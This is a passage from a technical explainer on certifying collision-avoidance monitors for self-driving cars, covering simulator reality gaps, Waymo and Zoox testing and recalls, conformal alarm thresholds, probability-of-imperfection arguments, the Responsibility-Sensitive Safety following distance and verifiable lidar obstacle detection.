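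Importance sampling works well when it covers the right region. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) simulated a car braking behind another. The rule for a safe starting position assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated cars could brake at only 3. Of the runs that started from positions classed as safe, 0.845% ended in a crash. Establishing that figure took 100 million ordinary samples. Importance sampling approached it quickly, while a bound based on ordinary sampling varied widely between attempts. The paper's model of where the crashes lay still left some of them out.

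### How far to trust the simulator

Every simulated result also depends on the simulator. Tests can miss real failures if the simulated conditions are easier than real driving, and can lead engineers to look for faults that don't exist if the conditions are harder. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. It cites evidence that failures found in simulation only partly recur on physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

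Sensor simulation is a particular concern for a monitor, which may act on nearly raw data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that CARLA and similar simulators model lidar by tracing straight rays from the sensor to surrounding surfaces, and that simulators often omit effects such as delay and drift. If every ray returns a clean point, a monitor tested in simulation will never miss a dark trailer that reflects little light. The CARLA experiment with five versions of a driving network used a lidar monitor, so its coverage figures may be too high.

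*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured the difference between simulation and reality on a physical platform with obstacles roughly a metre away. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, the purely simulated camera view scored 0.21 against the real one. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual objects, scored 0.93 and cut the lidar error by more than 60%. However, it needs a physical vehicle for every run, so it loses much of simulation's speed advantage.

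A similarity score, good or poor, does not prove whether a monitor would behave the same way in simulation and in the real world. Researchers need to check whether the same test ends in a crash in both, but they seldom do. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions.

Only a small rate of simulator error is acceptable. If a simulator wrongly records a success in 1 demand out of 500, the monitor's real miss probability is about 1 in 500 even when the simulated record is perfect. That is twice the limit in the worked budget. To show that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands, engineers would have to repeat about 6,000 of the simulated successes physically without seeing a miss, according to the zero-failure formula.

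Companies seem to know the limits of simulation. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries. The experts wanted to move more tests into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, but they still relied on physical tests where hardware faults, communication delays or sensor effects mattered.

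### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Kusano and colleagues give the most detailed public account of a company's scenario tests, describing those Waymo ran in 2022. For its launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists and the rest with vehicles. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising. Waymo compared its software with a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the danger, a standard that no real driver meets all the time. The software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, and it met this requirement.

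All the scored runs were simulated, mostly with sensor data from staged encounters. Before each launch, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track and checked that the simulator had shown at least as many collisions as the track did. Overstating collisions is a safer error than missing them. Even if all 70 pairs had matched, the simulator could still disagree with the track in up to about 4% of scenarios.

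Waymo also checked its library against 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. The library did not cover 106 of them, about 25%, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo then added scenarios for the missing cases. If the 419 cases were typical of demands on the monitor, a test based on the old library would have left out about a quarter of demands, while the budget in the worked example allows for leaving out less than a thousandth. Measuring how much the additions helped would require a new set of events.

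The method was not designed to evaluate a monitor. Its scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, and Waymo tests sensor failures separately. Waymo also sees little need to add scenarios that the model driver passes easily, but these are some of the most important cases for a monitor. For example, an attentive human will stop for a trailer in plain view, and the monitor has to act only when the primary system misses it.

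Waymo has since made these tests one part of a larger argument. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses them as an example of how evidence from one method fits into a safety case. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a major change, on the grounds that no single measure is enough.

### Zoox's safety case

Zoox combines nearly all of these methods in a framework, published in August 2026, that estimates how many miles its robotaxis will drive per collision, per injury and per death. Zoox weights the results of its crash-seeking simulations by how often the fleet meets each situation, and adds evidence from replayed drives and staged tests. It tests the vehicle's hardware and firmware by injecting faults on test rigs. In a separate set of rare emergencies, which hardly affect the overall estimate, the robotaxi must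 do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. Human drivers then supervise the new software on the road before Zoox approves it for driverless use.

Weighting by the fleet's exposure is correct for the crash rate of the whole car but would be wrong for the monitor's miss probability. Popov and Strigini point out that those weights have to follow the demands on the monitor instead of driving. Zoox apparently measures its monitor separately, since a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes a team that defines performance measures and validation plans for the collision avoidance system. But the published framework includes no miss probability. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox also leaves out the fleet's current crash estimate and does not define how much safer than a human the car must be to count as "significantly safer".

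Qi Hommes, who is in charge of system design at Zoox, told Axios that 3 million miles of driving have given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That is plausible for collisions but much less so for deaths. Collisions are common enough to count, and the regulator had logged 123 involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. Human drivers in the United States average about one death per 74 million miles, so even a car several times as dangerous would probably drive 3 million miles without one.

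### What the tests left out

Three Zoox recalls show the kinds of situation that a test programme can leave out. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had crept out of a driveway and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explains that the software had made an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would keep going. Within two days, Zoox used simulation to establish that the problem arose only above 40 mph. So the simulator could represent the failure, but Zoox found it only after a real crash. Vehicles leaving driveways were also the largest gap Waymo had reported in its own library, more than two years earlier.

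A month later, in San Francisco, an electric scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of somebody lying right next to it. Zoox paused its driverless operations and updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles.

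Collision tests are badly suited to finding this fault because the danger begins after the first impact, when many scenarios would already have ended. Waymo's 2022 collision count, for example, left out any contact with a stationary Waymo car. A monitor could also miss the danger if it watches only the road ahead or depends on the same tracking. Zoox had a separate system that detects impacts, but the recall report describes it as alerting remote staff and doesn't mention it holding the car still.

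The latest recall followed an incident on 20 June 2026, when an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 robotaxis then running the software, which might not detect heavy smoke. Campbell (2026) mentions in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that the regulator had recently called on companies to improve how their cars respond to emergencies.

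The recall report leaves the cause blank and does not identify which system braked. This may have been a successful intervention if the monitor braked, but the monitor may not have been needed if the primary system did. Smoke is also a possible shared cause of failure, since it can obscure the view of cameras and lidar on both systems.

Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. With one event in roughly 3 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 120 million miles to one per 540,000. If an engineer added heavy smoke to the simulated tests and weighted it by this record, the weight could be about 40 times too high or more than 5 times too low.

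## Setting an alarm threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Engineers can use a collection of dangerous situations to choose the monitor's alarm threshold as well as to test the monitor. A statistical method called conformal prediction lets them set the threshold so that the probability of a miss is no higher than a stated limit. The method works with any score, even a crude one, and needs few examples, but the limit is weaker than it first appears.

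### Ranking the unsafe examples

Luo and colleagues apply the method to their driver-warning system. A prediction model estimates where nearby vehicles will go, and the score is the distance it predicts to the nearest one, so a low score means danger. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect recorded situations and keep the ones that turned out to be unsafe, meaning that the real distance fell below a chosen limit.
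2. Run the prediction model on each of these and note the score it would have given in advance.
3. Sort the scores.
4. Place the threshold so that few or none of the unsafe examples score above it, and raise an alarm whenever a new situation scores at or below it.

Suppose there are 19 unsafe examples, and the one that looked safest had a predicted distance of 6 metres. The engineers set the threshold at 6 metres, and then a twentieth unsafe situation arises. If it is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 by predicted distance. The monitor misses it only if it looks safer than all 19 examples, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%.

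If engineers set the threshold at the highest score among n unsafe examples, the probability of missing a new unsafe situation is 1/(n + 1). A target miss rate of ε therefore requires at least 1/ε − 1 unsafe examples. With more examples, engineers can lower the threshold so that a few examples score above it, which reduces false alarms. For a 5% target and 199 examples, they can use the tenth-highest score, because a new unsafe situation has a 5% chance of ranking in the top ten of all 200. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting about 1.5 times the minimum, or about 30 examples for a 5% target.

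The limit on the miss rate holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score causes more false alarms. Luo and colleagues showed this with a second system, which predicts whether a robot will fail to pick up an object. With a sensible score and a 5% target, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the good grasps. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of the good grasps.

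The method relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order of the old examples and the new one was equally likely. This is weaker than independence, so two unsafe situations in the same drive may resemble each other, provided that each could have come from the same pool as the calibration examples (the ones that set the threshold). Engineers may collect far more unsafe situations than ordinary driving contains, because the ranking uses only unsafe ones. But the unsafe examples must contain each kind of situation in the same proportion as on the road.

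### What the 5% refers to

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the engineers might have collected, but they collect only one set and install one threshold. That threshold will be cautious if the set happens to include a dangerous case that looks safe, and too lax if all 19 cases are obvious.

The installed threshold misses more than 5% of unsafe situations if none of the 19 examples came from the 5% that look safest. The chance of that is 0.95^19, or 38%. The chance that the threshold misses more than 15% is 0.85^19, or just under 5%, so a miss probability of about 15% is still plausible.

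A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, in general, the coverage of an installed threshold follows a Beta distribution that narrows as the calibration set grows. With 199 examples and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the plausible worst-case miss rate falls from about 15% to about 8%. However, the chance of missing more than 5% is 46%, because the threshold is still set for an average miss rate of 5% and the actual rate can be higher or lower.

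Engineers who want 95% confidence in their threshold need 59 examples, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05. The zero-failure formula also requires 59 straight successes to show a miss probability of 5%, because both samples must be large enough to very probably include one of the hardest 5% of cases. If a threshold at the highest of the 59 scores causes too many false alarms, the engineers can collect more examples and use a lower rank. The second-highest of 93 scores or the third-highest of 124 gives the same assurance. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, a general procedure of this kind.

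| Highest acceptable miss probability | Unsafe examples needed, on average | Unsafe examples needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |

For a 5% target at 95% confidence, an exact calculation shows that the conventional approach needs 59 examples. Conformal prediction needs about a third as many because its guarantee is weaker. Luo and colleagues make the difference look much larger by saying that the conventional approach needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². Their formula gives about 600 for the same target and confidence because it comes from a general-purpose inequality that ignores how rare the misses are.

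### One rider or a whole fleet

Most riders will face at most one situation in their lives that requires the monitor to raise an alarm. The average miss rate across possible calibration sets is a reasonable figure for them, because they cannot know whether the engineers' set produced a better or worse threshold than usual. Luo and colleagues make this argument for individual drivers and accept that the guarantee is less useful to a company with a large fleet, since misses could come in clusters.

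Every car in a fleet uses the same threshold, so an unlucky calibration set gives the whole fleet a poor monitor. With a 5% average guarantee, a fleet operator would expect 50 misses over 1,000 demands but could plausibly have nearly 150. The operator therefore needs the high-confidence version of the guarantee, as does a regulator who has to approve the fleet.

### The driver-alert tests

Luo and colleagues tested the warning system on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore) and a Lyft dataset (about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each). They took one vehicle trajectory at random from each scene, because trajectories within a scene are correlated. Their distance measure treated vehicles in the car's direction of travel as closer than those to the side. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes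 and about 50 from Lyft. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

The average miss rate stayed within its guaranteed limit on both datasets, for targets of a few per cent. On nuScenes the system raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe cases, which is impressive given the steep trade-off between misses and false alarms described earlier. This is probably partly because the definition of "unsafe" was mild. The nuScenes calibration set had only about 105 trajectories, so around half of them counted as unsafe. Those were close approaches in ordinary traffic, which are probably much easier to predict than the rare failures that would cause a crash. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a monitor that brakes, because it would mean a false alarm about every half hour if each case stands for a 20-second scene.

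The researchers also checked whether misses tend to occur together. Across the 100 Lyft splits, the variance of the miss rate was between 0.00096 and 0.0024. They describe this as very low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 to 5 percentage points, which is large for target miss rates of 2% to 10%. The formula in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives about the same spread from chance alone, with some 50 unsafe examples for calibration and a similar number for testing. The check therefore showed no sign of extra correlation, but it used only one trajectory from each scene, so it could not have detected misses that cluster within a single drive.

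### Limiting both errors

Many later failure detectors for robots, including those in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), apply the same ranking to successful runs instead of failures. Engineers then need no examples of failure, but the guarantee limits only how often the detector interrupts a run that would have succeeded, so a detector could meet it and still miss every failure.

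*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on both missed failures and false alarms. Its detector reads the internal signals of a learned model that controls a robot arm. A failure counts as detected only if the alarm comes by the time the mistake becomes apparent. The calibration procedure tries many thresholds and keeps those for which the data support both limits with 90% confidence. If there are none, it returns no threshold.

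The procedure returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. When it did return one, the limits on false alarms and misses both held on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the experiments and the miss limit in 57% to 90%. An ordinary conformal method always returned a threshold, but it kept its false-alarm limit in at most 21% of experiments with unfamiliar tasks.

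Returning no threshold is useful because engineers learn before deployment that the score cannot separate safe runs from unsafe ones well enough. The targets here were loose, though, with false-alarm limits of 10% to 50%. A Google language model labelled the failure times from video, so the limit on misses is only as reliable as those labels.

### Many decisions in one drive

Engineers also have to decide what counts as one example, because 19 consecutive frames of the same approach to a lorry provide little more information than one frame. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) solves this by using only the first unsafe state in each run, so the guarantee applies per run instead of per moment.

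Calibration can also require alarms to come early enough, by using scores from before the failure. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed an alarm that tells test pilots to abort a manoeuvre. They calibrated it on 50 simulated flights in which sideways acceleration exceeded its limit, taking one score from each flight 0.25 seconds before that happened, so any later alarm counted as a miss. They repeated the calibration with ten sets of flights and tested on 500 more, and the miss rate stayed below its target. However, the test and calibration flights came from the same simulator, so exchangeability held by design.

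For a car, the equivalent is the last moment when braking would still prevent the crash. Scoring each demand at that moment would bring the guarantee much closer to the miss probability, although the brakes would still have to work.

The closest work to a monitor for a self-driving car is *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The method draws the planned path on the front camera's image and prompts a general-purpose vision-language model to judge whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision in the CARLA simulator. This nearly matches the definition of a demand, but a real primary system might change its plan in that time.

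The target was to catch at least 90% of unsafe frames in scenarios that the calibration set did not contain. A single threshold for unsafe frames, which is essentially Luo and colleagues' method, caught only 77.5% with one model and 80.5% with another. Giving more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one raised these figures to 89.6% and 88.4%. But this version also raised alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe frames, which is too many for a car to brake at every alarm.

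Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable. The 40,455 frames came from only 90 simulated episodes, based on 30 scenarios, and the test scenarios were new. The guarantee therefore did not strictly apply, though the method still came close to its target.

### Examples from the wrong source

Since real demands are rare, most calibration examples for a car would have to come from simulation. Calibration on simulated data can fail badly on real data, as Dolgov (2026) shows for satellite images in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*. Dolgov trained a model on computer-generated images to estimate a satellite's position and orientation, and calibrated its margins of error to contain the true values 90% of the time. The margins did so on new synthetic images. But on photographs of a real mock-up, the orientation margins contained the true value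 only 9% to 15% of the time under a harsh lamp and 21% to 38% under soft light.

The model was deliberately simple and the subject was a spacecraft, so a car's monitor might lose much less. But the problem was not visible in the calibration data, and a larger synthetic calibration set would only have produced a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure.

Examples from an older primary system have a similar weakness. After an update like the one that lowered the monitor's coverage in the CARLA experiment, a threshold calibrated on the old version's demands no longer has a valid guarantee. Luo and colleagues reply that engineers can easily collect a new dataset after such a shift, because they need only about 50 unsafe examples. That is true for a target miss rate of a few per cent, but a target of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 examples, which the car in the worked budget would need about 100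 million miles to supply.

### Changing conditions

A threshold that keeps misses within a set limit on clear days can allow too many at night. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated a camera-based object detector to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night it missed 28% to 36%. These percentages count all objects, most of which were probably no danger to the car. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

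Separate thresholds also require enough examples from each condition, and the car has to detect which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues found that their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog, one of the conditions where a single threshold had failed.

Recalibrating for different manoeuvres can matter more than recalibrating for each new city. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports on a simple predictor of vehicle movement that assumes constant speed and heading. Its error exceeded 23.9 metres in 10% of cases in Boston, and the equivalent figure in Singapore was 23.7 metres. But the figure rose from 20.2 metres when vehicles drove straight to 29.7 metres when they turned.

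Robust conformal prediction, one of statisticians' two main ways to allow for a shift, keeps its guarantee as long as the shift stays below a stated size. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies it to monitoring. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that this size has to be smaller than the permitted error rate. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the method could tolerate hardly any shift.

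Lin and colleagues prefer adaptive conformal prediction, which corrects itself as it goes. After each prediction, the monitor compares the outcome with its margin of error and updates the error level it aims for:

new level = old level + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size, set to 0.005 in the tests. Each error lowers the level, which widens the margin and makes the monitor more cautious. Over a long period, the error rate approaches the target however conditions change. In simulations of small racing cars, this method, combined with retraining the prediction model, caught a larger share of upcoming collisions than the alternatives in nearly all cases.

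But the long-run guarantee covers all moments of driving, so a monitor could miss every moment that calls for an alarm and still keep its overall error rate below 10%, if those moments are rare enough. In the tests, an ordinary conformal monitor with a 10% error target caught only 66% of coming collisions in familiar conditions, and 56% when five of the car's 21 lidar rays were missing. An adaptive method that corrected itself using only the moments that call for an alarm would avoid the problem, but it would have to learn from crashes.

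### One miss in 10,000

A target miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 unsafe examples, even for the average guarantee. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning system that relies only on the ranking of scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the target miss rate. With 1,000 examples, such a system would raise an alarm in at least about 90% of safe situations.

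*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gets around the limit by extrapolating. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the most extreme 5% of the calibration scores and extends it beyond the data. To allow for error in the fit, it uses the cautious end of a confidence interval. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the most cautious version met targets as strict as 1 in 100,000 in nearly every setting. With only 1,000 examples, the fit uses just 50 scores, and at the strictest target the calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of attempts.

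They also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of daily data. Their limits met a target of 1 in 10,000 over the following 38 years. This was not a severe test, because at that rate the river would be expected to exceed the limit only about 1.4 times in that period.

Extrapolation assumes that the hardest cases continue the pattern of the moderately hard ones. This is plausible for river floods, because a record flood is a larger version of an ordinary one. It is less plausible for a monitor that misses an overturned lorry because its training data contained nothing similar. The monitor may give the lorry the same score as an empty road, and a curve fitted to the scores of 1,000 ordinary vehicles would not predict that.

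## Proving a simple monitor correct

The lower the target miss rate, the more examples engineers need, whether they are counting successes or setting a threshold. A very simple monitor can reduce this need, because if engineers can show that it has no design fault, they don't have to measure how often design faults cause a miss.

Littlewood and Rushby trace the idea to Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim they were free of faults, so its target was to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The second system was hard-wired and far simpler, and its design might well have had no faults. A regulator might accept this as probable, though not as certain. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine the probability that one system has no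 faults with the failure rate of the other, then extended the result to monitors.

### A product that needs no independence

The probability of imperfection is the chance that a monitor is not perfect in the sense defined earlier, and so has a design fault that could cause a miss. The argument has four steps:

1. The car crashes only if the primary system fails and the monitor misses the failure.
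2. A perfect monitor never misses, so a monitor that misses must be imperfect. The crash rate is therefore no higher than the rate at which the primary system fails while paired with an imperfect monitor.
3. Perfection is a fixed fact about the monitor's design, the same on every road and at every moment. If engineers know how often the primary system fails, learning that the monitor is imperfect tells them nothing more about whether it will fail in the next mile.
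4. Engineers can therefore multiply the two figures.

Failures in mechanisms that both systems use, such as a common sensor, need a term of their own:

crash rate ≤ rate of crashes from shared mechanisms + (primary system's failure rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect)

The earlier multiplication argument was wrong because both systems tend to fail in the same hard situations. That overlap cannot invalidate this product, because step 2 already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor misses every demand.

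Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain the reasoning with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One urn holds a ball for every situation the system could meet, and the black balls are the situations where the primary system fails. The other holds a ball for every program the monitor's developers might have written, and the black balls are the flawed programs. Drawing a black ball from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

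With the worked budget's demand rate and crash target, the monitor's probability of imperfection can be at most 1 in 1,000 if the two systems share no failure mechanisms. If shared mechanisms cause one crash per 200 million miles, they use up half the target, and the limit becomes 1 in 2,000.

Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible to claim that the probability of a monitor being imperfect is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The evidence for such a claim would include a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it, and failure-free tests. Tools can also generate a monitor's code directly from a formal statement of the property. A single test failure disproves the claim of perfection, and the engineers then have to replace the monitor.

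They admit, though, that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. A developer would struggle to show a low probability from a track record alone, because by the rule described earlier, a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection would require 998 similar monitors, all perfect.

A probability of imperfection also means something different from a miss probability of the same size. A monitor that misses 1 demand in 1,000 lets crashes happen at a low but steady rate. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect most likely has no design fault that would make it miss, but if it has one, so does every car in the fleet. In the worst case, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter would have 500 serious crashes in three months, though its operator would surely notice the problem much sooner.

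Multiplying in a third figure, the miss rate of an imperfect monitor in tests, would lower the bound. Unless the tests use real demands, it would also bring back the assumption of independence, which may not hold because a flawed monitor could fail in exactly the situations that the primary system mishandles.

For false alarms, the probability that the monitor is imperfect can also be multiplied by the probability that an imperfect monitor raises one, because false alarms come from the monitor alone. This extra multiplication is needed more for false alarms than for missed hazards, because there is no low demand rate to keep the product small. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that where false alarms have serious consequences, the probability of an imperfection that causes them may have to be as low as 1 in a million. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm,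 about 1 in 1,000 could be enough.

### When beliefs about the two numbers are linked

The product is valid if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may be linked. If the primary system does badly in tests, the assessor may suspect that the company misunderstood the problem, and so trust its monitor less.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company understood the problem, in which case the demand rate and the monitor's chance of being imperfect are both negligible. If it did not, demands arise every 10,000 miles and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. On average, there is one demand per 100,000 miles and a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection, which matches the budget. But the expected crash rate is 0.1 × 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one crash per 10 million miles, ten times the target.

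Littlewood and Rushby anticipated this difficulty. For pairs like the one at Sizewell B, they set aside a probability, perhaps 1 in 100,000, that some common mistake defeats both systems, and treat the remaining beliefs about the two as independent. If the main system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the total is 2 in 100,000, half of it from the common mistake. They think this allowance is unnecessary for monitors. A monitor that checks a safety property is so different from the system it monitors that an assessor can plausibly judge the two separately, apart from any shared mechanisms.

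Zhao and colleagues look for results that hold whether or not the assessor's two beliefs are independent. One such result, which Littlewood and Povyakalo had found earlier, is that an assessor can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95% sure that demands arise no more than once per 100,000 miles, and 95% sure that the probability of imperfection is at most 1 in 1,000, they can be at least 90% sure that the product of the two quantities meets the budget.

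That leaves a 10% doubt, and if the doubt is justified, the crash rate could be very high. In one example, an assessor is 95% sure that the main system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, and 95% sure of a similar claim about the simple one. The assessor can still guarantee only that the average failure probability is at most about 5%, nearly all of it from the doubts. If the assessor can also set limits that the two probabilities certainly do not exceed, even loose ones of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the guaranteed average falls to about 5 in a million.

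Testing adds little to confidence that a monitor is perfect, because one that fails once in a billion cases would also pass any feasible test. Zhao and colleagues relax the claim to "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability below some tiny limit. In one example the limit is 1 in a million, and the assessor initially believes that at least 90% of the programs the developers might have written would be perfect. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the program is not even quasi-perfect could still be 4.7%, and after 100,000 it could be 2.5%. By the same formula, reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3.4 million tests, so most of the confidence has to come from analysing the design.

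If the claim is relaxed from perfect to quasi-perfect, the monitor's few failures might all coincide with failures of the primary system, so their probability has to be added to the product rather than multiplied into it. If a car meets one hazard per mile and its maker reserves half the crash target for these failures, a quasi-perfect monitor can miss no more than one hazard in 200 million.

### A safe distance that follows from physics

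Proving a monitor correct requires a property precise enough to prove things about. The best-known candidate is the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. For two cars in the same lane it is:

safe gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
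- b_min is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve.
- b_max is the hardest that the front car could brake.

The first three terms add up to the longest distance the rear car could need to stop. The last is the shortest distance in which the front car could stop. If the gap is at least the difference between them, and the rear car brakes as soon as the gap shrinks to that value, it will stop before it reaches the front car. (A negative result means that any gap will do.)

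Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. The rear car responds in 0.3 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and then brakes at 7 m/s² or more. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The safe gap is 4.2 + 0.1 + 15.0 − 12.1, or about 7.2 metres.

If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 5 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 13.2 metres. A monitor that enforces a gap of 7.2 metres will then let it crash, even though the formula, the proof and the code are correct.

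Other rules in the set cover cars side by side and rights of way at junctions. Together, the rules are meant to make crashes impossible if every road user follows them. But the formula takes the gap and the speeds as given, and a monitor that gets them from the primary system's perception will not brake for a trailer missing from the list of objects. A sound formula also does not guarantee useful warnings, since the monitor built on these rules did so badly in the highway tests.

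### Lidar detection with stated limits

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues addressed the perception problem by analysing an existing lidar method that has no learned parts. The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. Starting with the lowest beam, the method takes the points where neighbouring beams land and calculates the slope of the line between each pair. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the method classifies the upper point as part of an obstacle.

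They prove exactly when the method detects an upright object on a flat road. If two beams hit the object, the line between the points they hit is vertical. The slope then rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. If only one beam hits the object, the method detects it only if the slope from the last point on the road exceeds 10 degrees. Further results cover leaning objects, objects raised off the ground, sloping roads and small errors in measured distance.

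With the lidar on Waymo's cars, these conditions guarantee detection of anything at least half a metre high within 75 metres, under three constraints:

- Every beam that hits something must return a measurable signal. Smoke, fog and rain can prevent this, and so can very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces.
- The object must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 cm at 75 metres.
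- At least one beam must land on the road in front of the object, so the main lidar cannot cover the nearest 6.7 metres.

No such list exists for a learned detector. An engineer can see from the simple monitor's list that the guarantee does not cover a dark trailer, or a low object such as a tyre at long range. The guarantee also covers less in bad weather. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold.

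The researchers tested the method on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were outside the blind zone and could have collided with the car. An automatic check passed 7,402 of these. They inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was too large or misplaced, and in the other 10 the method had split one vehicle into two.

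If the 7,565 successes were independent, the zero-failure formula would put the miss rate below about 1 in 2,500. They were far from independent, because the same vehicles appear in frame after frame. All 10 split detections, for instance, were of one vehicle. The final count also depends on the researchers' own judgement of the 163 doubtful cases.

### From detection range to a speed limit

A guaranteed detection range leads to a guaranteed safe speed. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, build a monitor around the same lidar method. It compares the obstacles it finds with the primary system's list and brakes if the list lacks one that the car could hit. For stationary obstacles above a given height, the car can always stop in time if its speed stays below

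v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking, L is the delay before braking starts, and D is the guaranteed detection range less a safety margin.

The simulated lidar can measure distances up to 100 metres. But it has only 32 beams, so it is guaranteed to detect something as low as the back of a saloon car (75 cm) only out to about 21 metres. With braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the car can stop within that distance from a speed of at most 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h.

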